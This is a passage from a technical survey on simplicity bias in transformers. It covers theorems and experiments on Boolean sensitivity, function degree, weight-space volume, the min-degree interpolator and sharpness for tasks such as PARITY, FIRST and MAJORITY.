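where C does not depend on the string or its length. When ε is positive, B can't exceed (1 + 1/√ε) to the power L, so the change shrinks like 1/n. Every weight setting then fails on every non-constant function once strings are long enough, and a random draw adds nothing. The theorem therefore concerns ε = 0, where the blowup has no upper limit. Its proof runs as follows:

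1. The last operation before normalization adds the bias vector b₂, which has D entries. Hold every other weight fixed and let b₂ vary at random. For the variance to be nearly zero, b₂ has to cancel the differences among the entries in D − 1 independent directions at once. If it has to land within a fraction r of its range in each direction, the probability is about r to the power D − 1. For D = 512 and r = 1/2, this is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴.
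2. Choose a number ζ slightly below 1 and allow each layer a magnification of up to n^(ζ/(2L)). The probability that any position exceeds this limit, in x or in any of the n strings one flip away, is at most of order n^(2 − (D−1)ζ/(2L)).
3. If no position exceeds the limit, B(x) and B(x′) are each at most of order n^(ζ/2). The change in the output is then at most of order n^(ζ−1), which tends to zero. On long strings it is smaller than 2ξ, so no flip can carry the output from one side of the margin to the other, and x has sensitivity zero.
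4. The same argument can cover many strings at each length. With n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings, the failure probabilities still add up to a finite number over all lengths. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, it follows that with probability 1 only finitely many lengths fail.

All transformers except a set of zero volume in weight space therefore have at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n. The exponent grows with width D and shrinks with depth L, which agrees with the samples of Bhattamishra and colleagues. The theorem also holds for normally distributed weights of small enough variance. Kövér and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that it extends to Xavier normal initialization.

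A function with fewer such strings than the bound has zero volume. PARITY, sparse parities and FIRST have no such strings, so their volume is zero. This holds for FIRST even though its average sensitivity is only 1, because the theorem concerns the whole sensitivity profile.

Kövér and colleagues argue that random transformers are biased toward low-sensitivity functions, and don't find them simply because such functions are more numerous. For comparison, they consider a Boolean function drawn uniformly at random. A given string has sensitivity zero if all n of its neighbours share its output, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings, so the expected number with sensitivity zero is exactly 1. For long strings, this number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, compared with 1 for a random transformer. The difference in counts is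 more informative, because a random transformer has at least polynomially many such strings, while a random function has one on average.

### How far the theorem reaches

At ordinary lengths, the bound is larger than the number of strings that exist. For D = 512 and L = 4, the exponent is 511/8 − 5 = 58.875, so at n = 100 the formula gives about 10¹¹⁸ strings, although only about 10³⁰ exist. The bound exceeds the total number of strings at every length from 2 to 533, so the theorem cannot take effect for this network before n = 534.

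Ruling out FIRST requires only one string of sensitivity zero, but with the available bound on the constant C, the proof guarantees such a string only at lengths no computer could process. The bound contains the factor exp(4Ds), where s is the sum, over the layers, of how strongly the key and query matrices can stretch a vector. Even with s = 1 and D = 512, this factor is about 10⁸⁸⁹, and n has to outgrow it. The true constant may be much smaller.

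Kövér and colleagues therefore also sampled transformers on strings of length 100. They drew weights in four ways and sampled 500 networks for each, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 16 to 1,024. The vast majority of strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity under all four. They suspect that the true number of such strings grows exponentially with length, which would make the polynomial bound very loose. These networks had a small positive ε, whereas the theorem assumes ε = 0, so the experiment supports the general claim of low sensitivity but does not test the theorem.

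They then trained transformers on several functions at length 100, with 10,000 training strings each:

| Function | Strings of sensitivity zero | Volume according to the theorem | Result of training at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | none | zero | not learned |
| Sparse parities of 5 to 50 bits | none | zero | similar to PARITY |
| FIRST | none | zero | learned perfectly |
| MAJORITY | about 84 percent | not determined | learned perfectly |

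The theorem groups FIRST with PARITY, but in training FIRST behaves like MAJORITY. Kövér and colleagues attribute this conflict to the theorem's restriction to very long strings. In the earlier single-head model of FIRST, any fixed attention score is enough up to some length and fails beyond it. A function can therefore have zero volume when the network has to be right at all lengths, even though training easily finds weights that are right at every length in use. Results for sparse parities also depend on the setting, since the transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues learned parities of 4 bits in strings of 40.

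Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY has positive volume, and they cite successful training as evidence. This evidence is weak, because training succeeded just as well on FIRST, which they prove has zero volume.

Their own proof also seems to refute the conjecture. Steps 1 to 3 apply to any string chosen before the weights are drawn, so they apply if we choose one string of each odd length n in which ones outnumber zeros by exactly one. If the width is more than about six times the number of layers, the failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so almost every transformer has sensitivity zero at all but finitely many of these strings. But MAJORITY has sensitivity (n + 1)/2 at each of them, so almost every transformer fails to compute it with a fixed margin. Intuitively, flipping one bit near a tie barely changes the mean of the bits, and random weights almost never magnify that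 change into a fixed difference.

The same reasoning applies to any function that is non-constant at infinitely many lengths, because at each of those lengths there is a string where flipping some bit changes the output. If the reasoning is correct, zero volume at unlimited length doesn't distinguish PARITY from MAJORITY. The evidence that separates functions by volume comes from sampling at fixed lengths.

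### From small volume to "unlearnable"

Training can find functions that randomly sampling weights misses. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that transformers learn PARITY on strings of up to 20 bits, although none of their 10 million random transformers computed it on 5 bits.

Teney and colleagues show how this can happen in feed-forward networks. They trained ReLU networks to reproduce a detailed photograph, and the complexity of the networks' functions rose during training. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, complexity fell back to its initial low level. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' sizes, so the complexity must have depended on their precise arrangement, which a random draw is very unlikely to produce.

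The architecture's bias still affected the networks' outputs on inputs outside the training data. In a task based on sums of integers modulo a fixed number, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but generalized only on the version whose answers changed most slowly with the input. Some networks with other activation functions solved all versions once Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the activations.

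In a preliminary experiment, Teney and colleagues started ReLU networks from weights that computed a complex function and trained them further on simpler data, and the complexity eventually disappeared. This counts against the idea that trained networks are simple only because they stay close to a simple starting point. Teney and colleagues conclude that the architecture shapes both untrained and trained networks.

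Kövér and colleagues instead base their claim of unlearnability on a Bayesian argument. Updating on data by Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of weight settings, but a set of weight settings that had probability zero before the update still has probability zero afterwards. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. To narrow the gap, they cite results by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Dziugaite and Roy, which relate the volume of weights that compute the target function to how well randomly drawn networks generalize when they fit the training data.

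Like the theorem, this argument applies only to functions that the network must compute at all lengths, because only those have zero volume. A single length has finitely many strings, so if some weights compute a function there with more than the required margin, slightly different weights normally compute it too, and its volume is positive. Bayes' rule therefore allows a network to learn PARITY on 20 bits or FIRST on 100.

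The probability P(f)/P(data) depends on how large P(f) is relative to the volumes of the other functions that fit the data, so knowing that P(f) is small but positive isn't enough to tell whether the imagined learner will end at f. If the training strings rule out every other function, the learner ends at f with certainty, however small P(f) is. If other functions also fit, only those with larger volume are more likely results than f, and which functions these are depends on the data.

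## Which function training picks when the data leave a choice

Suppose the target function is x₁x₂, the product of two bits, and x₁ is +1 in every training string. Both x₂ and x₁x₂ then fit the data exactly. A learner that favours low degree picks x₂, which has degree 1 rather than 2, and is wrong on every string with x₁ = −1, where x₁x₂ equals −x₂. More training strings with x₁ = +1 would not help, because the two functions agree on all of them.

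A network that outputs real numbers can also learn a mixture,

(1 − α) x₂ + α x₁x₂

which equals x₂ on every training string, whatever α is. Researchers call α the leakage. It is 0 if the network has learned x₂ and 1 if it has learned the target. On strings with x₁ = −1, the output is (1 − 2α) x₂, so the sign is wrong unless the leakage is at least 1/2. By measuring α after training, experimenters can see which of the fitting functions the network has chosen.

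### Freezing one bit in pointer value retrieval

In pointer value retrieval, the first few bits of a string select a window of later bits, and the answer is some function of that window. For example, if the string 10100101110 has a three-bit pointer and two-bit windows, the pointer is 101, or 5 in binary. Counting starts at 0, so this selects the sixth window after the pointer, which holds 11. If the function is PARITY, the answer is "even".

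Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, used this task to test for a low-degree bias. They froze one bit at +1 during training and let it vary during testing. Their prediction uses the influence of a bit, which is the probability that flipping it changes the output on a random string. In terms of the Fourier-Walsh coefficients, the influence of bit k is

Inf_k(f) = Σ c_S², over all sets S that contain k

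and the influences of all the bits add up to the average sensitivity.

A learner with a low-degree bias drops the frozen bit from every product. It therefore learns g, the function f with bit k set to +1. Its error, measured as half the mean squared difference over all strings, is then exactly the influence:

½ · mean of (f(x) − g(x))² = Inf_k(f)

For a function with outputs +1 and −1, we can check this by counting. The functions f and g agree whenever bit k is +1. On the other half of the strings, they differ only where flipping bit k changes the output, and the squared difference there is 4. Multiplying ½ by ½ by 4 gives 1, so the error equals the probability that flipping bit k changes the output. In the two-bit example, this probability is 1.

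Another plausible learner would choose the fitting function with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which outputs 0 on every string outside the training data. If the target function outputs +1 or −1, this learner's error is 1/4 whichever bit is frozen. We can therefore distinguish the two learners by freezing bits with different influences and comparing the errors.

The main experiment used 11-bit strings with a three-bit pointer, windows of three bits (shorter at the end of the string) and MAJORITY as the function. Bit 4 lies in only one of the eight windows, and flipping one bit of a three-bit MAJORITY changes the result half the time, so its influence is 1/16. Bit 6 lies in three windows and has an influence of 3/16. Abbe and colleagues froze each of the eight non-pointer bits in turn and averaged 40 runs per setting. They tested three architectures:

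- a feed-forward network with four hidden layers, whose error was close to the influence;
- a transformer, whose error was also close to the influence;
- an MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with feed-forward networks across positions, whose error followed the influence but with an offset.

The coefficients during training explain the difference. With bit 6 frozen, the feed-forward network and the transformer first learned the products that exclude bit 6, and these soon accounted for most of the fit. The MLP-Mixer learned the constant 1 and the single bit x₆ equally, although the constant has lower degree.

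Gradient descent does not always favour low degree. For example, a linear regression model outputs b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. If x_k is always 1, then b and w_k have the same gradient, so they change by the same amount at every step. If both start near zero, each ends up with half of the required constant, which is a leakage of 1/2. Abbe and colleagues found that adding layers to linear networks or making their initial weights smaller moved the error towards the influence.

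### The min-degree interpolator

The same idea extends to training data in which any combination of bits is missing. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) defines an interpolator as a function that fits all the training data, and the min-degree interpolator as the one with the smallest degree profile. The smaller of two profiles is the one with less weight at the highest degree, and ties are broken at the next degree down. For example, if the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is frozen at +1, both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit and have degree 2. The second is the min-degree interpolator because it has less weight at degree 2.

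There is always exactly one min-degree interpolator. If two different interpolators had the same profile, their average would also fit the data and have a smaller profile.

The missing strings need not involve a frozen bit. Consider three-bit MAJORITY when the first two voters never both vote −1 during training. The quantity (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then zero on every training string, so we can add any multiple of it to the target without changing the fit. Adding x₃/2 times this quantity cancels the triple product and gives

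(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

which has degree 2 instead of 3. When both voters do vote −1, this function outputs 2x₃ − 1. It returns +1 if the third voter disagrees with them, although MAJORITY is −1, and it returns −3 if the third voter agrees.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the min-degree interpolator ignores every bit that never varies in training. If an interpolator uses such a bit, replacing the bit with its constant value of 1 gives a function that still fits the training data and has a smaller degree profile. A learner that follows the min-degree rule therefore fails on every target that depends on a bit held constant in training, as in the two-bit example.

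### Proofs for simpler networks

Abbe and colleagues prove that some networks simpler than transformers learn the min-degree interpolator. One is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the output weights a. The proof has three steps:

1. On strings of d bits, a random hidden unit responds only weakly to products of many bits. For suitable activation functions, its squared coefficient on a product of k bits is of order d⁻ᵏ on average.
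2. To produce a product of k bits, the output weights must make up for this weak response, so representing a function costs a squared weight norm of roughly Σₖ dᵏ · W_k, where W_k is the function's weight at degree k.
3. Gradient descent that starts from a = 0 ends at the interpolator with the smallest norm. As d grows, weight at the highest degree dominates the cost, so this interpolator approaches the min-degree one.

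The theorem requires the target and the missing strings to involve a fixed number of bits while the string length and the number of hidden units grow. The activation function also matters, because ReLU hidden units respond no more strongly to products of three bits than to products of four. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU model on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen at +1. The model replaced the first product with x₁x₂, but it gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. A polynomial activation produced the min-degree interpolator.

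The second proof is for diagonal linear networks, in which each bit's coefficient is a product of L weights, with L at least 2, and a separate weight b supplies the constant. The target is linear and one bit is frozen. If all weights start close to zero, b grows at a steady rate from the start, but the frozen bit's coefficient grows slowly because the gradient of each weight in the product contains the other small weights as factors. Before that coefficient can grow much, b has supplied almost all of the constant. Starting from small enough weights makes the final leakage as small as desired.

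Abbe and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer fully connected linear networks, under a condition on the initial weights, and conjecture that it holds for deeper ones. These linear results cover only the choice between a single frozen bit and a constant, so they don't show that training favors a product of two bits over a product of three.

### What transformers do

For transformers, the min-degree rule is an observation without a proof. The main experiments used three targets on 15-bit strings:

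| Target | Strings missing from training | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | those with x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| x₁x₂ | those with x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the string closed into a circle | those with x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | the target, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 |

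The transformers had 12 layers and bidirectional attention, and trained on every string except those deliberately left out. Averaged over ten runs, the functions they learned were very close to the min-degree interpolator in all three cases. The appendix covers more targets, including MAJORITY.

The third target allows a numerical check. When the first three bits are all −1, the replacement for x₁x₂x₃ outputs 7, whereas the true product is −1. This gives a squared error of 64 on one eighth of all strings, or 8 on average. The transformers' measured error was 8.14. When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for outputs that change when the bits are reordered, the error fell to 0.95. Favouring another kind of simplicity, here symmetry, can therefore weaken the low-degree bias.

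Other experiments in the same work found several departures from the rule:

- **Other architectures.** Feed-forward networks and very wide two-layer networks learned mixtures with noticeable leakage. For feed-forward networks, larger learning rates increased it.
- **Few irrelevant bits.** Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on the product of four bits with one of them frozen. When the string contained only these four bits, the transformer almost recovered the full product. The leakage fell rapidly as they added irrelevant bits.
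- **Causal attention.** In transformers that let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and that had no positional embeddings, leakage depended on where the bits were. On 16-bit strings, it was 0.55 for the product of the first two bits with the first one frozen, and 0.47 for the last two with the last one frozen. In six other placements it was at most 0.15. With positional embeddings, the largest value in any placement was 0.17.

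Language models normally use causal attention, so the last result matters for them. The bias mostly remains in the version with positional embeddings, but only for products of two bits in eight placements.

### Training in order of degree

The min-degree rule also predicts which function training picks when the training strings have at most r bits equal to −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one function of degree r or less then fits the data. When the target is the product of k bits and r = 1, that function is x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1). It is correct for strings with no −1 or one −1, but outputs −3 instead of +1 for strings with two. In feed-forward networks trained on 15-bit PARITY with different limits r, the coefficient of the full product shrank and the lower-degree terms grew as the limit fell, which matches the rule's prediction at least in direction.

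The degree curriculum uses this to make PARITY easier to learn. The network first trains on strings with few bits equal to −1. Once the loss falls below a threshold, it moves on to sets that allow more −1 bits, until it has seen all the training strings. At each stage, the new solution can build on products that the network has already learned.

Abbe and colleagues tested the curriculum on feed-forward networks. They raised the limit in steps of 4 for 16-bit PARITY and steps of 1 for 30-bit PARITY. Networks trained with the curriculum needed fewer examples than those trained on the same strings without it. Ordinary training failed on 30-bit PARITY even with 100,000 examples.

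However, strings with few −1 bits are rare in random data. Among 100,000 random 30-bit strings, about 16 have five or fewer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect the curriculum to work better if the experimenter can choose the training strings for each stage. The experiment doesn't show whether the curriculum helps transformers.

### Sparse functions with clean and noisy labels

In the experiments so far, the experimenter chose which strings to leave out. Random training strings of 40 bits also leave a choice of function, because 30,000 strings are a tiny fraction of the trillion that exist. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs in this setting, tuning both extensively and measuring accuracy on new strings with correct labels.

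| Target | String length | Share of wrong training labels | Transformers on new strings | LSTMs on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY of all bits | 40 | none | poor, and struggled to fit the training data | learned easily |
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | 0 to 20% | near perfect | about 50% |
| Majority of 5 bits | 50 to 200 | up to 30% | near perfect | below 75% at greater lengths |
| One fixed bit | 100 to 700 | up to 30% | near perfect | below 75% at greater lengths |
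| Random function of 5 bits | 50 | 10% | perfect on all ten functions | below 75% |

For both kinds of parity on 40 bits, each training set had 30,000 strings and each validation set had 10,000. On the parity of 4 bits, the LSTMs reached 100 percent accuracy on the training strings but stayed near chance on new strings, so they had learned one of the many other functions that fit the training strings.

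When some training labels were wrong, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, for example near 90 percent with 10 percent noise. They had therefore learned the intended rule without fitting the wrong labels, although some transformers began to fit them if training continued for long enough.

Another experiment put both kinds of parity into one dataset. In 15,000 strings of 30 bits, the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs fitted all the training data, and on new strings they were nearly perfect on full parity but at chance on sparse parity. Transformers reached about 75 percent training accuracy, with nearly perfect results on sparse parity and chance on full parity. Since each network trained on both tasks at once, poor settings for one task can't easily explain the contrast.

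The advantage of transformers has limits. They could learn the parity of 4 bits among 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but every run overfitted with 1,000. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results on the parity of 5 bits among 100. On strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned the full and the sparse parity. Success also depended on the optimizer, since both architectures failed on the parities with plain stochastic gradient descent and learned them only with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

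The contrast between architectures also nearly disappeared in a version with variable-length inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols between the bits, so that the relevant bits no longer had fixed positions. Both architectures then learned the tasks on short inputs, but neither generalized well once inputs exceeded about 40 symbols for parity or 100 for majority. Transformers did better only when the lengths varied little. Their advantage on sparse functions may therefore depend partly on the relevant bits always being in the same positions.

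### Sensitivity during training

To see what networks learn when there is no rule to find, Bhattamishra and colleagues built 20 datasets, each containing 1,000 random 40-bit strings labeled by coin toss. They trained 100 transformers and 100 LSTMs across these datasets and measured average sensitivity after each pass through the data. Sensitivity rose gradually in both architectures, but by the time the training error reached zero, the transformers had learned functions of much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

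This comparison is fairer than one between untrained networks because both architectures fit the same labels. It also used the small initial weights common in practice, for which untrained transformers and LSTMs differed little in sensitivity, so the final difference is hard to attribute to starting sensitivity alone.

On the sparse functions, sensitivity also rose during training. The transformers learned the target and so ended at its sensitivity, while the LSTMs that overfitted ended far above it. Stronger regularization, which penalizes or disrupts complicated solutions, made the LSTMs take longer to fit the data on sparse parities but did not stop them from overfitting. Even more regularization kept them from fitting the data.

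Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a bias toward low-sensitivity functions does not directly explain why transformers succeed on sparse functions. They think the two may be related, but don't know how transformers find the relevant bits or why LSTMs fail to.

### The same function with different weights

Training can also arrive at different weights that compute the same function. The hand-built transformer for MAJORITY has equal attention scores. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a one-layer transformer with one-dimensional vectors learned MAJORITY on strings of length 11 and was fully accurate at length 301 in all ten runs. But after training, ones attended mostly to ones and zeros to zeros.

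The post is informal and its network is far smaller than any practical model, so its result is only modest evidence. But the result agrees with the earlier ones on FIRST, where training also found weights other than those in the proof.

### Low degree, low sensitivity or few bits

Low-degree functions often have low average sensitivity and depend on few bits, so biases toward each of these properties can predict the same experimental result. In the two-bit example, x₂ has lower degree than x₁x₂, lower average sensitivity, and fewer relevant bits. The experiments with random labels measured only sensitivity, which is an average of degrees, so they can't distinguish a bias toward low degree from one toward low sensitivity either.

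The exact leakage is more informative. For the two-bit example, the average sensitivity of the mixture is (1 − α)² + 2α², which is smallest at α = 1/3. The fitting function with the lowest average sensitivity is therefore a mixture of x₂ and x₁x₂, whereas the min-degree rule predicts α = 0, which gives x₂ alone. The second transformer experiment, on x₁x₂ with only the pair x₁ = x₂ = −1 missing, allows a similar comparison. Every interpolator there has the form (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + α x₁x₂.

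| What the learner minimizes | Leakage with x₁ frozen | Leakage with one pair missing | Output on the missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree profile | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Average sensitivity | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Sum of squared coefficients | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| (Correct target) | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Abbe and colleagues report that the transformers with bidirectional attention had leakage close to zero in both cases. This matches the min-degree rule and counts against exact minimization of average sensitivity. The random features proof suggests how the two rules can differ. Average sensitivity multiplies the weight at degree k by k, but the norm in that proof multiplies it by about dᵏ, a far heavier penalty on high degrees.

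These differences show up only in the size of the output. If the answer is the sign of the output, −3 and −1 count as the same answer, so experiments that record only accuracy would not distinguish a bias towards low degree from a bias towards low sensitivity in this case. The leakage also does not rule out a weaker bias that favours low sensitivity without exactly minimizing it.

Sparsity alone does not explain the results either. In the first two transformer experiments, the target and the min-degree interpolator depend on the same bits, and the transformers still learned the lower-degree function. Transformers also do not always find the sparsest function that fits the data. When the target is the parity of 4 bits among 40, 1,000 random examples are almost certain to rule out every other function of four or fewer bits, yet all the transformers trained on that many examples overfitted.

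Results from two studies at length 100 suggest that none of the three measures predicts by itself which targets transformers can learn. The parity of 5 bits has average sensitivity 5, degree 5 and 5 relevant bits. MAJORITY has average sensitivity of about 8 and degree close to 100, and it depends on all 100 bits. The parity is lower on all three measures, so it should be easier to learn. But Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results on it, while the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained learned MAJORITY perfectly.

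The full degree profile does separate them. Most of MAJORITY's weight is at degree 1, so each bit alone gives some information about the answer. The parity has no weight below degree 5, so no group of four or fewer bits gives any. This difference concerns whether gradient descent can find a function at all, rather than which function it chooses among those that fit the data. The hardness proofs for sparse parity, covered in a later section, directly address whether it can find one.

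## Why small weight changes break transformers that compute sensitive functions

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for PARITY gives wrong answers when one of its weights changes by 1 percent, but they tested only one weight of one network. Hahn and Rofin prove more generally that, on long enough strings, a small random change to the weights typically ruins any transformer that computes PARITY, provided that its positional encodings are bounded and it is wide enough for its depth. This is because a highly sensitive function requires either large weights or a large layer norm blowup, and random noise in the weights removes the blowup.

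### Large weights or a large blowup

Hahn's O(1/n) bound limits the effect of a flip on every string, but it becomes useless when attention scores are large. Hahn and Rofin derive a bound that holds on nearly all strings and does not depend on the scores in the first layer:

1. In the first layer, how much attention a position attracts depends only on its place in the string and its own bit. Rank the positions by the attention that their place alone attracts. On a typical string, at least a quarter of the positions ranked above the q-th hold the more attractive bit, so the q-th position gets a share of at most about 4/q. Over all positions, these shares add up to order log n. If we flip the bits one at a time, the shifts in first-layer attention therefore also add up to order log n, however large the scores are.
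2. Each later layer enlarges the effect of a flip by at most a constant times two normalization factors, one for the string and one for its flipped neighbour.
3. Combining the layers and averaging over the n flips limits the sensitivity of f at the string x:

s(f, x) ≤ C · √(n log n) · ( B(x)² + mean of B² over the n neighbours of x )

B is the blowup defined earlier. C depends on the weights and the width but not on the string or its length. C grows exponentially with the size of the key and query matrices from the second layer up.

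The first step fails on a few strings. For example, a head that computes OR can attend to any one in the string. On the all-zero string, flipping any bit draws nearly all the attention to that bit. Such lopsided strings are rare, and the bound holds for all but a share of H/n² of the strings, where H is the number of heads per layer. Averaging over all strings then gives

C · mean of B(x)² ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

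where as_n(f) is the average sensitivity at length n.

For PARITY, the first term on the right is √(n / log n), which is about 4.7 at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000, so either the weights or the blowup must grow with the length of the string. For FIRST, the term is 1/√(n log n), which shrinks, so the bound doesn't require either to grow. A transformer for FIRST does need attention scores that grow like log n, but these are in the first layer and do not count towards C. The new bound avoids the error of the O(1/n) bound, which made FIRST look as hard as PARITY.

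MAJORITY is an intermediate case. Its average sensitivity is about 0.8 √n, so the bound does not require the average blowup to grow with n. But a nearly balanced string has a sensitivity of about n/2, and the bound for single strings requires a blowup of roughly n^(1/4) on that string or its neighbours. A transformer that computes MAJORITY therefore has to magnify small differences near ties, and near-ties make up a shrinking share of all strings as n grows.

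### Noise in the weights removes the blowup

To measure how fragile a network is, take the vector θ of all its weights except the positional encodings and add a random vector Δ of length ρ. The sharpness is the average squared change in the output T:

sharpness = mean of ( T with weights θ + Δ − T with weights θ )²

over all strings of length n and all directions of Δ. Suppose that the network outputs +1 and −1 and that its width D is more than 12 times its number of layers L. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for small ρ and long strings,

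sharpness ≥ as_n / n − L · exp(−γD)

where γ is a positive constant. If the outputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the first term becomes as_n/(2n). The proof runs as follows:

1. Part of the noise falls on the bias that the network adds just before normalization. As in the theorem of Kövér and colleagues, a random bias is very unlikely to leave the entries almost equal, which a large blowup requires.
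2. With high probability, each layer's normalization factor then stays below about n^(3/D), so B² is at most of order n^(6L/D). By the bound on s(f, x), the noisy network's average sensitivity divided by n is at most of order n^(6L/D − 1/2) · √(log n). This tends to zero when 6L/D is less than 1/2, which is the condition D > 12L. The term exp(−γD) covers the chance that the noise on a bias happens to be unusually small.
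3. The noisy network therefore has almost no weight at degrees close to n. If the original function has a lot of weight there, the two functions must differ on many strings.

In the third step for PARITY, let u be the noisy network's coefficient on the product of all n bits. Then u² is at most the noisy average sensitivity divided by n, so u tends to zero as n grows. The mean squared difference from PARITY is at least (1 − u)², which tends to 1.

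In the hand-built transformer, the final normalization has to magnify a value of only about 0.0000015 when the input has 1,000 symbols. If noise changes this value by about 0.0001, the noise is over 60 times larger than the value itself. Normalization then magnifies the noise, and the output hardly depends on the parity.

For PARITY, as_n/n equals 1 at every length, so in a wide network the bound is close to 1. The squared change would be 1 if the network's output became zero on every string, losing all information about the parity. For a typical random Boolean function, the bound is about 1/2. For MAJORITY it is about 0.8/√n and for FIRST it is 1/n, so both tend to zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect sharp minima for MAJORITY and FIRST, but it does not prove that their minima are flat.

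Ordinary models easily meet the width condition. Hahn and Rofin give the example of LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers and so needs a width above 384. Its actual width is 4,096.

At a fixed input length, small enough noise in the weights changes the outputs as little as we like. The theorem instead fixes the size of the noise and lets the strings grow. However small the noise is, it makes a transformer for PARITY fail beyond some length. The theorem does not give this length, which Hahn and Rofin list as a limitation. For length generalization, they conclude that even if training approaches a solution that is correct at every length, the trained network will fail on long enough strings, because training only gets close to the ideal weights.

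The theorem also covers weights that depend on n, as long as C stays bounded. Multiplying the first layer's attention scores by log n, which Chiang and Cholak found works for FIRST, therefore does not help with PARITY. Large scores in later layers do raise C, and Hahn and Rofin describe a network that uses them to avoid the theorem's limit. One position holds a value close to PARITY divided by n, and another holds its negative. Another layer multiplies its scores by n² and attends to one position or the other depending on the parity, so it can output a value very close to PARITY. The theorem also does not cover the four-layer network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because C includes the size of the positional encodings, which grows without limit in that network.

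### From sensitivity to degree

For outputs of +1 and −1, the identity that links average sensitivity to degree turns the main term of the bound into

as_n / n = Σₖ (k/n) · W_k

A function with substantial weight at degrees proportional to n therefore has sharp minima on long strings. For example, if half of its weight is at degree n/2 and the rest is at low degrees, the bound is about 1/4. Hahn and Rofin present this as proving, for the full transformer architecture, a link that Abbe and colleagues could prove only for simpler networks.

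But the theorem only separates degrees that grow in proportion to the input length from degrees that do not, so it proves only part of what Abbe and colleagues observed. Their transformers learned x₂ rather than x₁x₂, and combinations of two-bit products rather than a product of three bits. The theorem does not distinguish between these functions, because their degrees are fixed and k/n tends to zero for all of them. It also does not explain why Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good results on the parity of 5 bits among 100, since the bound there is only 5/100.

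### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers with two layers, two heads and a width of 128 on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and the mean of the bits, at every length from 4 to 30. They trained ten networks for each function and length, with new random strings at every step, and discarded runs that did not converge. Each network was trained on about 10 million strings, enough to cover almost every string of up to 20 bits, so at those lengths the data determine the function. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured the change in the output.

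| Function | Main term of the lower bound | Limit for long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per added bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| MAJORITY | about 0.8/√n | 0 | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1/n | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/(2n²) | 0 | not significant |

For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length and was close to the limit of 1 by about 30 bits. For MAJORITY, the rise was 28 times smaller. The theorem concerns very long strings, so it did not guarantee this pattern at such short lengths. Because unconverged runs were discarded, the results cover only networks that found the function and do not show how often training finds it.

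Hahn and Rofin also trained on much longer strings, where sharpness still rose with length for MAJORITY but depended little on it for FIRST and the mean. They could not train networks to compute PARITY at those lengths. To save computation, they used networks of width 4. The theorem requires a width above 24 for two layers, so this experiment does not test it.

Hahn and Rofin also tested the trade-off between weight size and blowup by varying the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. For every function, networks with smaller weights had a larger blowup. At 5 bits, PARITY behaved like the other functions. As the strings grew to 10, 15 and 20 bits, PARITY networks needed more blowup at the same weight size, while networks for the other functions did not.

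They then followed training on PARITY at length 25, averaging over 39 converged runs. Sharpness rose steeply as the loss fell to zero, and the blowup jumped suddenly by a small amount. After that, weight decay gradually reduced the weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate. Sharpness fell somewhat with further training but levelled off well above the values for the less sensitive functions.

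In the remaining experiment, Hahn and Rofin drew random Boolean functions of 10 bits and trained a transformer on only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. They then used each trained network to label all 1,024 strings, which gave the function it had learned. This function had lower average sensitivity than the original, and the difference was larger with fewer training strings.

To compare sharpness fairly, they trained new transformers on the complete tables of both the original function and the learned one. The networks for the learned functions were less sharp than those for the originals. They repeated this for ten random functions, with ten training sets of each size per function and five new transformers for each learned function. When more than one function fits the training data, transformers therefore learn functions with flatter minima, but the experiment does not show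 that the flatness is the cause.

### Does training prefer flat minima?

The theorem describes the minima, not the path of training. It explains why transformers favour low-sensitivity functions only if training tends to end at flat minima when sharp ones also fit the data. Hahn and Rofin state this as a condition and say that proving results about training itself may require further technical advances.

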